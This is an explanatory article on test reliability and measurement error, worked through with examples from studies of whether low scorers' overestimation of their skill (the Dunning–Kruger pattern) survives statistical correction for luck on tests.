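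Omega requires a model that fits the answers, and Baker found that a model with one shared factor fitted badly unless a test had very few questions. Researchers also can't calculate omega if everyone or no one gets a particular question right, as in Brysbaert's data. The name also refers to two quantities. Omega total counts everything that groups of questions share, while a second version counts only what all the questions share. For the anxiety questions, omega total was 0.88 and the second version was 0.55. They differed because the positively and negatively worded questions formed two partly separate groups. A researcher who wants to treat a score as a measure of one skill should look at the second version as well.

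### Retests, parallel forms and raters

A retest gives the same people the same questions, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is the estimate of reliability. Changes in health, mood and concentration between the two tests count as error. So does real learning if some people learn more than others, but if everyone improves equally, the correlation stays the same. People can largely keep their rank order for decades. Revelle and Condon cite a Scottish study in which scores on the same ability test at ages 11 and 80 correlated 0.66.

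When students retake the same test, those who were lucky with the topics the first time will be lucky again, so retesting counts that luck as skill. Students may also remember their earlier answers, including the wrong ones, which makes the test look more reliable than it is.

A parallel form replaces the questions with similar ones, and the estimate is again a correlation. If students take both forms on one day, only the guesses and the choice of questions count as error. If they take them weeks apart, changes between the days count too. This method requires writing twice as many questions and making the forms equivalent. If the forms measure slightly different skills, the correlation understates the reliability of each.

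For essays, jokes or creative ideas, the marker is another source of error. Researchers measure it by having several people rate the same work. If the ratings are numbers, they usually calculate an intraclass correlation. For a single rater, this is:

Intraclass correlation = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

When each student has a different rater, a strict rater lowers some students' marks and not others', so differences in strictness count as error variance. When the same raters judge everyone, their strictness doesn't affect the ranking. The Spearman–Brown formula can also estimate how much averaging several raters would improve reliability. The orthopaedic supervisors' ratings had a reliability of only 0.27, but by this formula, averaging the ratings of five supervisors would have raised it to about 0.65.

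If raters sort work into categories such as pass and fail, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each pass 60% of students at random will agree on 52% of them, because both pass 36% and both fail 16%. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A high kappa or intraclass correlation shows only that raters agree about the work they scored. Even if they agree perfectly on an essay, it may understate the writer's skill because the writer had a bad day.

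The table shows what counts as error under each method:

| Method | Lucky guesses | Choice of questions | The day | The marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split halves, alpha, omega total | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Retest with the same questions | Yes, unless remembered | No | Yes | Only if markers change |
| Parallel forms on one day | Yes | Yes | No | Only if markers change |
| Parallel forms on different days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if markers change |
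| Two raters of the same work | No | No | No | Yes |

The right reliability estimate depends on what people are asked to judge about themselves. If students are asked how many of 20 questions they answered correctly, their score needs no correction for luck because it is exactly the number they were asked for.

A researcher who wants to conclude that students misjudge their reasoning has to treat lucky guesses, and questions that happen to suit a student, as error. Alpha, omega total and a parallel form given on the same day all do this. They count the effects of a good or bad day as part of the true score, which is reasonable when students assess themselves straight after the test, since a student may well know that she was tired.

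If students instead judge how good they generally are at logic, or where they stand over a term, day-to-day variation in their performance also counts as error. The best estimate of reliability then comes from giving parallel forms of the test several weeks apart, provided nobody teaches the students logic in between. Alpha usually overstates reliability for this purpose, so correcting with it leaves the estimate of insight too low.

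### Why reliability changes with the group

Every one of these estimates describes the scores of a particular group. If the standard error of measurement stays the same, the reliability depends on how widely the scores spread:

Reliability = 1 − (standard error)² / (standard deviation)²

The 100-point test in the first section had a standard error of 4 points, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84. In a group with a standard deviation of 6, its reliability would be 1 − 16/36, or 0.56, even though the questions and the standard error would be the same.

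Tighe and colleagues simulated 10,000 candidates who took the same examination twice, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.90. The 1,565 who passed the first time then took it a third time. Their second and third scores correlated at only 0.70, while the standard error stayed close to 3 points. Real medical examinations showed a similar pattern. Doctors could sit the second part of one qualification only after passing the first. From late 2005, the second part was more precise than the first, with a standard error of 2.8 points compared with 3.2, but its alpha was lower, at 0.83 compared with 0.91.

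Alpha can vary widely between small groups. In the same study, an examination in geriatric medicine with 15 candidates had an alpha of 0.48, and one in infectious diseases with six candidates had an alpha of 0.94. Their standard errors were almost the same, but alpha was higher in infectious diseases because those candidates differed more from each other.

Students at a selective university resemble the candidates who have already passed, so a researcher who tests them should not use the reliability of 0.84 from a national sample. She can instead estimate reliability from that sample's standard error of measurement and the standard deviation of her own students' scores, as long as the test isn't much too easy for them.

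Selection lowers both reliability and insight, but Spearman's correction corrects only for the lower reliability. In the national sample, the true scores have a variance of 84. Suppose each person's self-assessment is their true score plus a random error with a variance of 84. Insight is then √(84/168), or 0.71, and the observed correlation is 0.65. In the selective group, the true variance is only 20. If its members misjudge themselves by as many points as everyone else, their insight is √(20/104), or 0.44, and the observed correlation is 0.33. Even after a perfect correction, the selective students appear to know themselves much less well than people in general, although their errors are the same size. Many studies of self-assessment use university students, so selection may explain part of the weak average correlation.

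### Why precision varies along the scale

A single standard error is an average over people with different scores. If a person has the same chance, p, of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard deviation of her number correct is √(n × p × (1 − p)). On a 25-question test, this is 2.5 questions, or 10 percentage points, for someone with a true score of 50%. For someone with a true score of 90%, it is 6 percentage points, because her answer to each question is more predictable.

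On a multiple-choice test, people at the bottom don't have this advantage. Someone who guesses on 25 questions with four options each has a true score of 25%, but their observed score has a standard deviation of √(25 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 2.2 questions, which is about 8.7 percentage points. In a group made up only of guessers, some would score 16% and others 36%, but all would have the same true score, so the reliability of their scores would be close to zero.

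Yet adding guessers to an ordinary class can make the test look better. Suppose 90 students have an average true score of 75%, and their scores have a variance of 75 from true scores and 75 from error, so the reliability is 0.5. Ten guessers then join them, with true scores so far below the rest that the true variance of the whole group rises to about 290, while the error variance stays at 75. The reliability is now 0.80, but the test separates the original 90 students no better than before.

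A small standard error doesn't always mean that a test distinguishes people well. Two excellent students may both score near 100% on an easy test, with hardly any random error, even if one is far more skilled. A question gives the most information about people who have roughly an even chance of getting it right. *Exploring the genetic etiology across the continuum of the general psychopathology factor* gives an extreme example from psychiatry, a symptom score that is at or near zero for most people. The score's reliability peaked close to 0.9 among people 2.5 to 3 standard deviations above the mean on the underlying trait, and exceeded 0.70 only between 1.5 and 5.5 standard deviations above it.

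Item response theory can estimate such differences because it models each person's chance of answering each question correctly. Its reliability estimates also depend less on how widely the group's scores vary. *Measurement precision at the cut score in medical multiple choice exams* compares reliability at the pass mark in exams with wide and narrow score ranges. Classical methods gave 0.96 for the widest range and 0.56 for the narrowest, while item response theory gave 0.93 and 0.83. For a study of low scorers, precision near the bottom of the scale matters more than a single reliability figure for the whole class.

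### Comparisons between groups

Some researchers have assumed that low reliability is a problem for correlations but not for comparisons between groups. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, quote several papers that make this mistake. Random error doesn't change the average difference between, say, trained and untrained students in raw points. But it spreads out the scores within each group, so the difference looks smaller when researchers express it in standard deviations, as they usually do:

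Observed difference = true difference × √reliability

If two groups truly differ by 0.8 standard deviations, a test with a reliability of 0.5 will show a difference of about 0.57. The researcher will then need about twice as many people to detect the difference as with a perfectly reliable test.

When researchers group people by test score, imperfect reliability also puts some people in the wrong group. Baker gives the chance that a test puts someone on the correct side of the average as 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π, where R is the reliability and the angle is in radians. The chance is 87% at a reliability of 0.84 and 75% at 0.5. Picking out extreme scorers is harder. Baker calculates that a test needs a reliability of about 0.9 to place 80% of the people who truly belong in the top 5% in that group.

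Karvelis and Diaconescu point out that when people are grouped by their scores on one measure, measurement error can widen the gap between the groups on that measure while shrinking it on every other measure. In a quartile plot, if people know their true scores exactly, lowering the test's reliability from 1 to 0.5 widens the gap between the top and bottom quarters' test scores from about 2.5 to 3.6 standard deviations of true skill. The gap between their self-assessments shrinks from about 2.5 to 1.8.

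### The reliability of self-assessments

For a self-assessment with many questions, such as a knowledge survey, researchers can calculate alpha or omega as they would for a test. They can't do this for a single global question, because there are no other answers to compare it with and it can't be split into halves. With only one question, the formula for alpha would divide by zero.

One way to estimate a single question's reliability is to ask it again. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* reports reliabilities above 0.70 for single questions about loneliness that people answered on several occasions, and cites similar figures for self-esteem and life satisfaction, so a single question can be reliable. But these feelings are fairly stable, as a student's general opinion of her logical ability may be. Repeating the question works less well for her estimate of her score on a particular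 test. Ten minutes later, she will probably repeat the number she gave, and a month later, she will have forgotten most of the test. It would be better to ask her separately about several blocks of questions and see how well the answers agree.

Another solution is to pair the single question with a longer questionnaire about the same thing. Zhang and Colvin (2024), in *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment*, describe five ways to do this. The most common turns Spearman's formula round. If both measures reflect exactly the same judgement, their true correlation is 1, and so:

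Reliability of the single question = (observed correlation)² / reliability of the questionnaire

*Comparison of the Patient Enablement Instrument (PEI) with two single-item measures* applies this method to Finnish health-centre patients. The questionnaire had a reliability of 0.93 and correlated 0.50 with one single question and 0.84 with another, which gives estimated reliabilities of 0.27 and 0.76 for the two questions. When patients answered them again after two weeks, the kappas were only 0.21 and 0.29. Kappa is a strict measure here because it counts a move from 3 to 4 on a scale as complete disagreement, and some patients may have changed their minds. Even so, the second question could appear fairly reliable or very unreliable, depending on the method.

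Pairing a single question with a questionnaire usually underestimates reliability, because the two rarely measure exactly the same thing. In Zhang and Colvin's simulations of five-point rating questions, combining pairing with one of the other methods gave the most precise range for reliability in 94% of cases.

A researcher studying self-assessment could estimate the reliability of a global question by correlating it with a knowledge survey and assuming that the true correlation between the two is 1. If the observed correlation were 0.7 and the survey had a reliability of 0.93, like the one Nuhfer and colleagues used, the question's reliability would be about 0.53. The average of three equally good questions would have a reliability of about 0.77. The researcher could not use the skill test in place of the survey, because that would assume from the start that people know their own skill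 perfectly.

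## How much of the pattern survives correction for test error

A researcher who has estimated a test's reliability can correct the Dunning–Kruger pattern for luck, just as they can correct a correlation. Researchers on both sides of the debate have done this. The correction removed much of the low scorers' overestimation in Krueger and Mueller's *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, but almost none of it in data from Ehrlinger and colleagues. Their tests and methods differed, but the size of any correction also depends on whether the question is about people's scores or their skill.

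### Misjudging a score and misjudging a skill

Whether a wrong estimate of a test score counts against a person's self-knowledge depends on what she could have known at the time. Unreliability can therefore matter even when people estimate their result on one particular test, although, as Replication Index argues, the score is exactly what they got.

Eva, the unlucky student with a true score of 12, got 8 of 20 questions right. If she had predicted her score the day before, 12 would have been her best prediction, because nobody can foresee which questions will come up or which guesses will succeed. If she estimates her score after the test, the kind of bad luck she had matters. She may have noticed that several questions came from a chapter she had skipped, and if she judges her work well, she will lower her estimate. But she can't tell that most of her blind guesses were wrong.

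The argument therefore holds fully only for estimates that people make after a test, and only for luck that they can detect. Replication Index also remarks that students waiting for their exam results have no valid information for judging their performance more accurately. If that were true, they could detect luck no better after the exam than before it.

Sometimes the score itself matters. Dunning cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students in which those who got a D+ or lower on their final exam had expected a B− on average. A student deciding whether to start revising for a resit needs to know her grade, whether or not it reflects her skill. But Kruger and Dunning's theory is about people who lack a skill, and the students with low grades will have included some who knew the subject reasonably well but had a bad day.

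### How luck enters both sides of the comparison

Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, separate the two mistakes. They use "overconfidence" for a person's self-assessment minus her true score, and keep "overestimation" for her self-assessment minus her observed score. Since the observed score is the true score plus luck, it follows that:

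Overestimation = overconfidence − luck

Bad luck lowered Eva's score by 4 points and raised her apparent overestimation by 4, so she looks both less skilled and more overconfident than she is.

The model assumes that overconfidence changes linearly with true scores, with slope β. If β is 0, average overconfidence is the same at every level of skill. If β is −0.6, students whose true scores are 10 points higher are on average 6 points less overconfident. If β is −1, self-assessments do not rise with skill.

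In practice, researchers look at the slope of overestimation on observed scores. That slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the scores. If luck is unrelated to everything else, the covariance has two parts. Overconfidence varies with true scores, which contributes β × Var(T). Luck appears in overestimation and in the score with opposite signs, which contributes −Var(E). Dividing both parts by Var(X) gives:

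Expected slope = β × reliability − (1 − reliability)

Subtracting β from this leaves the bias that Feld and colleagues derive:

Bias = −(1 + β) × (1 − reliability)

If a test has a reliability of 0.5 and skill is unrelated to overconfidence in the class (β = 0), the expected slope is −0.5. Students who score 10 points higher will appear to overestimate themselves by 5 points less, even though strong and weak students are equally overconfident.

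If β is −0.6, the same test gives an expected slope of −0.8, so the bias is only −0.2. If β is −1, people have no idea how skilled they are, and there is no bias. The more closely self-assessments follow skill, the more test error distorts the slope.

### Judging before or after the test

The model so far describes predictions. In an appendix, Feld and colleagues extend it to estimates made after the test by splitting luck into a part that people know about and a part that they don't. They assume that people adjust their estimates fully for the known part. If k is the known share of the variance due to luck, only the unknown share still enters overestimation, and the formulas become:

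Expected slope = β × reliability − (1 − k) × (1 − reliability)

Bias = −(1 + β − k) × (1 − reliability)

The table gives the expected slope of overestimation on scores for a test with a reliability of 0.5.

| Share of luck that people know | Overconfidence unrelated to skill (β = 0) | Overconfidence falls with skill (β = −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| 0.4 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| 0.7 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
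| 1 | 0 | −0.30 |

In the middle column, the false pattern shrinks as people learn more about their luck and vanishes only when they know all of it. In the right-hand column, known luck can make the pattern look weaker than it is. Known luck spreads out people's scores without making their self-assessments less accurate, so each point of score goes with a smaller change in overestimation. When the known share is 0.4, the distortions from known and unknown luck cancel, and the uncorrected slope is right.

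A researcher who collects students' estimates after a test can't be sure which way test error has biased her slope unless she has some idea of how much of their luck the students noticed. If she collects predictions before the test, she at least knows the direction of the bias.

The timing of the self-assessment may also change β. A test gives people feedback on their skill, and Feld and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Ryvkin, Krajč and Ortmann in which feedback made people's self-assessments more accurate, particularly among the low-skilled. They therefore expect a weaker relationship between skill and overconfidence after a test than before it. A flatter pattern after the test could mean that students learned something about their general level, or only that they noticed how well that day's questions suited them.

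### Three ways to remove the luck

Krueger and Mueller calculated overestimation from one test and measured skill with another, so bad luck on the first test could no longer make a student look both unskilled and overconfident. This removes the false slope completely. But the second score also contains luck, which is unrelated to overestimation on the first test and flattens the measured slope. If the two tests are equally reliable, the expected slope is β × reliability.

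Test error was a serious problem in Krueger and Mueller's study. Feld and colleagues report test-retest correlations of 0.17 for the difficult test and 0.56 for the easy one. If the true slope had been −0.6, the expected slopes would have been only −0.10 and −0.34. The study could easily have missed a strong relationship, and Feld and colleagues suggest that this may be why Krueger and Mueller found no evidence of one.

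Kruger and Dunning also corrected for unreliability in their 2002 reply. Dunning later wrote, in a passage quoted by Replication Index, that such corrections had reduced the pattern only trivially.

Ehrlinger and colleagues, who describe the method in full, divide the slope of people's self-assessments on their scores by the test's reliability. In the model, self-assessments rise with true scores at a slope of 1 + β. Luck in the test scores reduces the measured slope to (1 + β) × reliability, so dividing by the reliability recovers 1 + β. The slope needs no correction for random error in the self-assessments, which scatters the points around the line without tilting it. The corrected line must also pass through the class averages, so the correction rotates it around the middle of the graph.

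Feld and colleagues used a method that economists call instrumental variables. Like Krueger and Mueller's, it needs a second measure of the same skill, the instrument, but it also makes up for the luck in that measure:

Estimate of β = Cov(overestimation, second score) / Cov(first score, second score)

If luck on the two occasions is unrelated, the numerator is β × Var(T) and the denominator is Var(T), so the ratio is β. With tests like Krueger and Mueller's difficult one, dividing the expected slope of −0.10 by 0.17 recovers the −0.6. The corrected estimate is less precise, though, because dividing by 0.17 also multiplies the sampling error by about six.

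The next table compares what the methods would give on average with a reliability of 0.5, if people know none of their luck.

| Method | Result if β = 0 | Result if β = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation against the same score, uncorrected | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Overestimation against a second score | 0 | −0.3 |
| Slope of self-assessments divided by reliability, then minus 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Second score as an instrument | 0 | −0.6 |
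| Slope of overestimation divided by reliability | −1.0 | −1.6 |

The last row shows a mistake that Feld and colleagues attribute to Ehrlinger and colleagues. They write that the 2008 paper regressed overestimation on performance and divided the result by the reliability. They are right that this procedure would only increase the bias. It doubles a false slope of −0.5, and when the true slope is −0.6, it implies that self-assessments fall as skill rises.

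Ehrlinger and colleagues divided the slope of self-assessments, rather than of overestimation, by the test's reliability. Their paper describes a regression of perceived performance on objective performance, and its formula for the intercept uses the average performance estimate, not the average overestimation. This correction is sound as long as the errors in self-assessments and scores are independent.

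The correction assumes that self-assessments are independent of luck on the test. This may not hold for Ehrlinger and colleagues' data, because they collected their estimates after the test. If people know some of their luck, it raises their self-assessments along with their scores, and dividing by the reliability magnifies this effect too. At a reliability of 0.5, a known share of 0.2 would turn a true slope of −0.6 into a corrected slope of −0.4. Using a score from another exam as the instrument avoids this problem, because the luck a student noticed on one exam is unrelated to her luck on the other.

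### Economics students and their grades

Feld and colleagues studied a second-year economics course at Maastricht University, where grades run from 0 to 10 and a student needs 5.5 to pass. Four weeks before the exam, students predicted their grades. Anyone who came within 0.25 points entered a draw for one of two €20 vouchers. The researchers used each student's average first-year grade as the instrument. This average typically covered eight courses, and the first year ended at least eight months before the exam. Of the 89 students on the course, 67 had complete data.

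The students predicted an average grade of 7.07 and got 6.45. Without correction, the slope of overestimation on grades was −0.77. Using first-year grades as the instrument changed it to −0.60, a statistically significant difference. The 95% interval for the corrected slope runs from about −0.74 to −0.46, so luck on the exam cannot plausibly explain the whole relationship.

Students who scored one grade point higher on the exam predicted grades only 0.23 points higher on average. After correction, a true score one point higher went with a prediction 0.40 points higher. The ratio of the two figures, 0.58, is the exam reliability implied by the correction. Luck in the exam scores had hidden much of what the students knew about their own skill, even though the change from −0.77 to −0.60 looks modest.

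The coefficients in Feld and colleagues' results table imply that a student at the 10th percentile of skill, with an expected grade of 4.5, would overrate herself by about 1.8 grade points, while one at the 90th percentile would underrate herself by 0.2. Their text gives 1.41 for the weaker student, which does not follow from the table, but either figure would be enough to make a failing student expect a pass.

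The instrument must measure the same skill as the exam, and the luck in it must not affect how confident students are. Good luck in the first year raises a student's average and may also make her overconfident. Students with high averages would then look more overconfident than their skill alone would predict, which would hide part of the negative slope. Feld and colleagues think any such effect is small, since luck mostly cancels over eight courses, and they treat their estimate as a lower bound on the strength of the relationship.

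The first condition is harder to check. The instrument, first-year grades, reflects general academic ability but can't pick up any talent a student has for this particular course. If students know their general ability better than their aptitude for a new course, as seems likely, the corrected slope overstates how well they judge their own skill, and −0.60 would also be an underestimate.

Dunning says that the effect "survived quite well" after correction for test error, and that his group now uses the technique whenever it can. The surviving effect is a relationship between skill and overconfidence, which may have causes other than the one he and Kruger propose.

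Feld and colleagues' published figures allow a rough test of how much is left to explain. The standard deviations were 0.86 for predictions and 2.01 for grades, which together with the slope imply a correlation of about 0.54 between predictions and grades. Dividing by the square root of 0.58 gives an insight of 0.71. If students at every level of skill had exactly this insight, and each made the most accurate prediction she could by moving it towards the class average to allow for her uncertainty, predictions would rise with true scores at a slope of 0.71², or 0.50, and β would be −0.50. The estimate of −0.60 is only a little steeper, and −0.50 lies well inside its interval. Most of what survived the correction is therefore what students would produce if they all had the same insight and allowed sensibly for their uncertainty.

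### An exam with an overestimate of 8, 7, 6 or 5 points

Ehrlinger and colleagues collected their data in a large psychology course. The exam had 22 multiple-choice questions and three essays worth six points each, for a maximum of 40 points. Before leaving the room, 124 of the 238 students estimated their percentile and their raw score. They sat another exam five weeks later. Raw scores on the two exams correlated 0.50, which the researchers used as their estimate of the test's reliability.

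| | Average score | Average estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter (33 students) | 22.2 | 30.4 | +8.2 |
| Whole class | 28.5 | 32.0 | +3.5 |
| Top quarter (27 students) | 34.8 | 32.9 | −1.9 |

Ehrlinger and colleagues worked from the line fitted to all the students, which puts the bottom quarter's overestimate at 8.4 points instead of 8.2. Correcting for unreliability reduced that overestimate to 7.2 points and the top quarter's underestimate from 1.7 points to 0.2. They concluded that the correction only minimally weakened the pattern, and Dunning later described its effect on low performers as negligible.

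The correction changed so little because the original line was nearly flat. The bottom and top quarters were 12.6 points apart in their scores but only 2.5 points apart in their estimates, so the slope was about 0.2. Dividing by the reliability of 0.5 doubles the slope to 0.4. At a score of 22.2, which is 6.3 points below the class average, this lowers the estimate, and so the overestimate, by 0.2 × 6.3, or about 1.3 points. If the original slope had been 0.4, the same reliability would have doubled it to 0.8 and lowered the overestimate by about 2.5 points.

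Dunning treats the small change after correction as evidence that the pattern is not an artefact of noise. The small change does count against the idea that students knew their skill well and the exam measured it poorly. But random self-assessments produce the same pattern at any test reliability, so the pattern would also have remained after correction in a class where nobody had any insight into their own skill.

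The 7.2 is the expected overestimate for a student whose *true* score is about 22, so it also does not describe the students in the bottom quarter. If scores followed a normal curve, the standard deviation was about 5 points for observed scores and about 3.5 for true scores, so only about 4% of the class would have had a true score that low. Most students in the bottom quarter had higher true scores and some bad luck on the test.

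Their expected true score comes from the formula that moves a score towards the mean in proportion to the reliability:

28.5 + 0.5 × (22.2 − 28.5) = 25.4

These students estimated 30.4 on average, so they overrated their true scores by about 5 points. The remaining 3 or so points of their apparent overestimation came from bad luck on the exam.

The least skilled quarter of the class, who would not necessarily be the students with the lowest test scores, would have true scores averaging about 24.0. On the corrected line, students at that level would estimate their scores at about 30.2, overrating themselves by about 6 points.

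| Question | Overestimate |
|---|---|
| How far above their actual exam scores were the low scorers' estimates? | 8.2 |
| How much would a student with a true score of about 22 overrate it? | 7.2 |
| How much would the least skilled quarter of the class overrate their true scores? | About 6 |
| How much did the low scorers overrate their true scores? | About 5 |

All four figures can be correct at once. The first applies to how well students predict their marks. Kruger and Dunning's claim is about unskilled people, so the figure of about 6 fits it best. The figure of about 5 shows how wrong a teacher would be to treat her 33 students as 8 points more overconfident than they should be.

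Even after correction, much of the low scorers' overestimate has nothing to do with low skill. The whole class overestimated its scores by 3.5 points on average, and since luck averages out over a class, it overestimated its true scores by the same amount. The low scorers' 5 points are therefore only about 1.5 more than the class average. Correction also changes the result for the top quarter, who seemed to underestimate themselves by 2 points. Their expected true score was about 31.7 and they estimated 32.9, so they had probably overrated their skill by about 1 point.

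The slope of overestimation in this class was about −0.8 before correction and −0.6 after it. The slopes in Maastricht were very close, at −0.77 and −0.60, although the students there made their predictions weeks before the test and this class made its estimates just after finishing.

The calculation is rough, partly because a correlation of 0.50 from 124 students has a 95% interval of about 0.36 to 0.62. That uncertainty alone would put the low scorers' overrating between about 4.2 and 5.8 points. The second exam probably also covered later parts of the course. A student who had learned the early material badly and the later material well would then lower the correlation, even though she had no bad luck on either exam. If the question is how well students judged their grasp of the first exam's material, the reliability to use is higher than 0.50. At 0.8, the low scorers' expected true score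 would be 23.5, and they would have overrated it by 6.9 points.

The students may also have noticed some of their luck. If their estimates reflected a share k of it, the observed slope of the estimates is (1 + β) × reliability + k × (1 − reliability), where 1 + β is the slope of the estimates against actual skill. With an observed slope of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.5, 1 + β equals 0.4 − k. As long as more skilled students did not give lower estimates, 1 + β can't be negative, so k can't have been above 0.4. At that limit, the low scorers had already lowered their estimates by 0.4 × 3.15, or about 1.3 points, to allow for bad luck on the exam. They would have rated their general level that much higher, and so overrated their skill by about 6.3 points instead of 5. Ehrlinger and colleagues already had the scores from the second exam and could have narrowed this range by using them as an instrument.

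They made the same correction to percentile ranks, where the reliability was 0.52, and the low scorers' overestimate fell from 49 points to about 44. This result is harder to trust because the correction assumes that luck is equally likely to be good or bad at every level of skill, but the best student in a class can only lose places through luck, and the worst can only gain them. Feld and colleagues also asked their students for percentiles but left the answers out of their analysis for this reason.

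### Debaters and their judges

The second study by Ehrlinger and colleagues had a much better measure. At a debate tournament at Cornell, 54 teams of two competed in six preliminary rounds and learned no results until all six were over. After each round, debaters estimated whether they had won, how they ranked among the four speakers and what score the judge had given them. Judges could give up to 30 points, though nearly all scores fell between 22 and 27. The analysis includes the 58 debaters who made estimates for at least three rounds.

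The weakest quarter of debaters thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. Ehrlinger and colleagues did not correct this gap for test error, because the tournament matched winners with winners and losers with losers. A strong team would meet harder opponents and start losing, which makes results inconsistent from round to round for reasons unrelated to luck. Instead, the researchers corrected the judges' scores, which had a reliability of 0.85 across the rounds. This reduced the low scorers' overestimate from 2.0 points to 1.9.

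These two figures do not match the group averages in the same paper. The weakest quarter predicted that the judges would give them 24.9 and received 23.8, a difference of 1.1 points. With an overall average of 25.0, their expected true score was 25.0 + 0.85 × (23.8 − 25.0), or about 24.0, which reduces the overestimate to about 0.9 points. The correction is small with either set of figures, but the overestimate may be only half as large as Ehrlinger and colleagues report.

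Here the correction was small because the judges' scores were reliable. The debaters' estimates rose by 1.6 points between the bottom and top quarters while their scores rose by 2.6, a slope of about 0.6. Dividing by 0.85 raises the slope to 0.72. The debaters' self-assessments therefore followed their skill much more closely than the psychology students' did, although the groups were small, with only about 11 debaters in the top quarter.

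Because the measure is so reliable, it also hardly matters how much of their luck the debaters detected. The corrected slope is 0.72 if they detected none of it, and the slope is about 0.55 if they detected all of it, still well above 0.4, the highest possible value for the psychology exam.

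## Whether accuracy itself changes with skill

Even after correction for luck, a slope can't show that unskilled people have less insight into their own ability than others do, because a slope would also appear if insight were equal at every level of skill. The shape of the relationship between self-assessed and actual skill is more informative.

If everyone judges themselves with errors of the same typical size, the dots on a plot of self-assessments against scores scatter equally around a straight line along its whole length. If unskilled people have less insight, the low end of the plot should look different. Their self-assessments may scatter more widely because they are guessing, or the line may be flatter there, because weak and very weak students give much the same answer, and steeper among stronger students, who can tell their levels apart.

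Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed a test for each of these signs. For uneven scatter they use a method that Glejser published in 1969:

1. Fit a straight line that predicts self-assessments from scores.
2. Subtract the line's prediction from each person's self-assessment. The difference is that person's residual.
3. Drop the minus signs, so that only the sizes of the residuals remain.
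4. Correlate these sizes with the scores. A negative correlation means that low scorers scatter more widely.

In the class of 12 students from the first section, the line predicts a guess of 12.0 for the student who scored 8. She guessed 15, so her residual is 3.0. The Glejser correlation for the class is −0.28, which means little with so few students. The largest residual belongs to the student who scored 9 and guessed 9. She was exactly right, but the line predicts 12.3 for her score. The Glejser test therefore measures how much self-assessments vary among people with similar scores, not how accurate those self-assessments are. It also treats guesses above and below the line alike.

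For the bend, the researcher adds the square of the score to the equation:

Self-assessment = a + b × score + c × score²

If c, the coefficient on the squared term, is positive, the curve gets steeper as scores rise. The Dunning–Kruger explanation predicts that c is positive and that adding the squared term explains significantly more of the variance in self-assessments than a straight line alone.

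### Results for intelligence

Gignac and Zajenkowski applied both statistical tests to data from 929 people in the general community. Participants took a visual reasoning test, the Advanced Raven's Progressive Matrices, and marked one of 25 boxes to rate their own intelligence relative to other people's. The Glejser correlation was −0.05, not significantly different from zero, and the relationship between self-rated and measured intelligence was almost entirely linear.

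Because the sample is so large, the 95% interval for the correlation is narrow, from about −0.11 to 0.01. If the typical residual shrinks steadily as scores rise, a correlation of −0.11 means that residuals are about 25% larger among the bottom quarter of scorers than among the top quarter. A larger difference is therefore unlikely, given the study's results.

Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the boxes into IQs. They used steps of 5 points, from 40 for the first box to 160 for the last. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people exceed. Hiller thinks someone who marks box 20 out of 25 more likely means that she is near the 80th percentile, at an IQ of about 112. In his view, the conversion made low scorers' errors look too small and high scorers' errors too large, which probably hid a difference between the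 two groups.

This objection is only partly right, because the Glejser test uses distances from the fitted line, not from people's actual IQs. Stretching every self-assessment by the same factor would leave the correlation unchanged, but Hiller's conversion stretches them unevenly. Neighbouring boxes differ by 1.5 IQ points in the middle of the scale and by 7.5 at the ends. Even the best scorers overestimated themselves in the original coding, so most people probably marked boxes in the upper half. If better scorers marked higher boxes, the conversion would spread out their answers more than those of low scorers, which would count against the Dunning–Kruger explanation. It could also make the line steeper at the top, which would count in favour of that explanation. Hiller recommends rerunning both tests on the converted answers, and admits that he can't be sure what participants meant by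 their marks.

He also recommends showing people the IQ distribution before they rate themselves. Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues had done this in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware* (2022). They showed the distribution to 281 people, mostly university students, who then estimated their own IQs on a slider from 55 to 145. The participants next took three timed 20-question tests, and the researchers used the average of the three results as their measure of general intelligence.

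| Kind of intelligence | Alpha of the test | Glejser correlation | Evidence of a bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.85 | −0.06 | None |
| Verbal | 0.65 | −0.17 | Uncertain |
| Numerical | 0.86 | 0.04 | Probably due to one participant |
| Spatial | 0.78 | 0.03 | None |

Quartile plots showed the Dunning–Kruger pattern for general, verbal and spatial intelligence, but the scatter was significantly uneven only for verbal intelligence. The correlation of −0.17 implies residuals about 40% larger in the bottom quarter than in the top. The squared term was also significant for verbal intelligence, but a more robust interval for it included zero.

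The verbal test was the least reliable of the three, but luck on it probably did not cause the uneven scatter. Luck adds scatter by making scores worse predictors of self-assessments, which can happen only if self-assessments follow true scores. These participants' estimates of their verbal IQ hardly correlated with their scores, so people with low verbal scores apparently did differ more in how they rated themselves. Hofer and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to admit shortcomings in verbal ability because it matters more to their self-worth, but that would explain overly high ratings more easily than widely varying ones.

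### Results for creativity

Lebuda and colleagues repeated the analysis for the creativity of people's ideas. In each of two studies, participants rated themselves before and after the task, both in absolute terms and relative to others, which gave four self-assessments per study. Quartile plots showed the Dunning–Kruger pattern in all eight.

The Glejser correlations were also negative in all eight cases, from −0.05 to −0.13, but only four were significant. Only the ratings people made after the task, comparing themselves with others, gave a significant result in both studies. One significant bend appeared in the first study but did not recur in the second.

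Lebuda and colleagues conclude that there is no strong support for the effect, though they allow that less creative people may be very slightly less accurate. The eight correlations average about −0.10, which implies residuals about 20% larger in the bottom quarter than in the top. The correlations are not independent, because the same people gave all four ratings in each study, but the averages were similar in two separate samples, so the difference may well be real. Some participants may have put little effort into both the ideas and the ratings, which could produce the difference without any lack of insight, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or finished too quickly.

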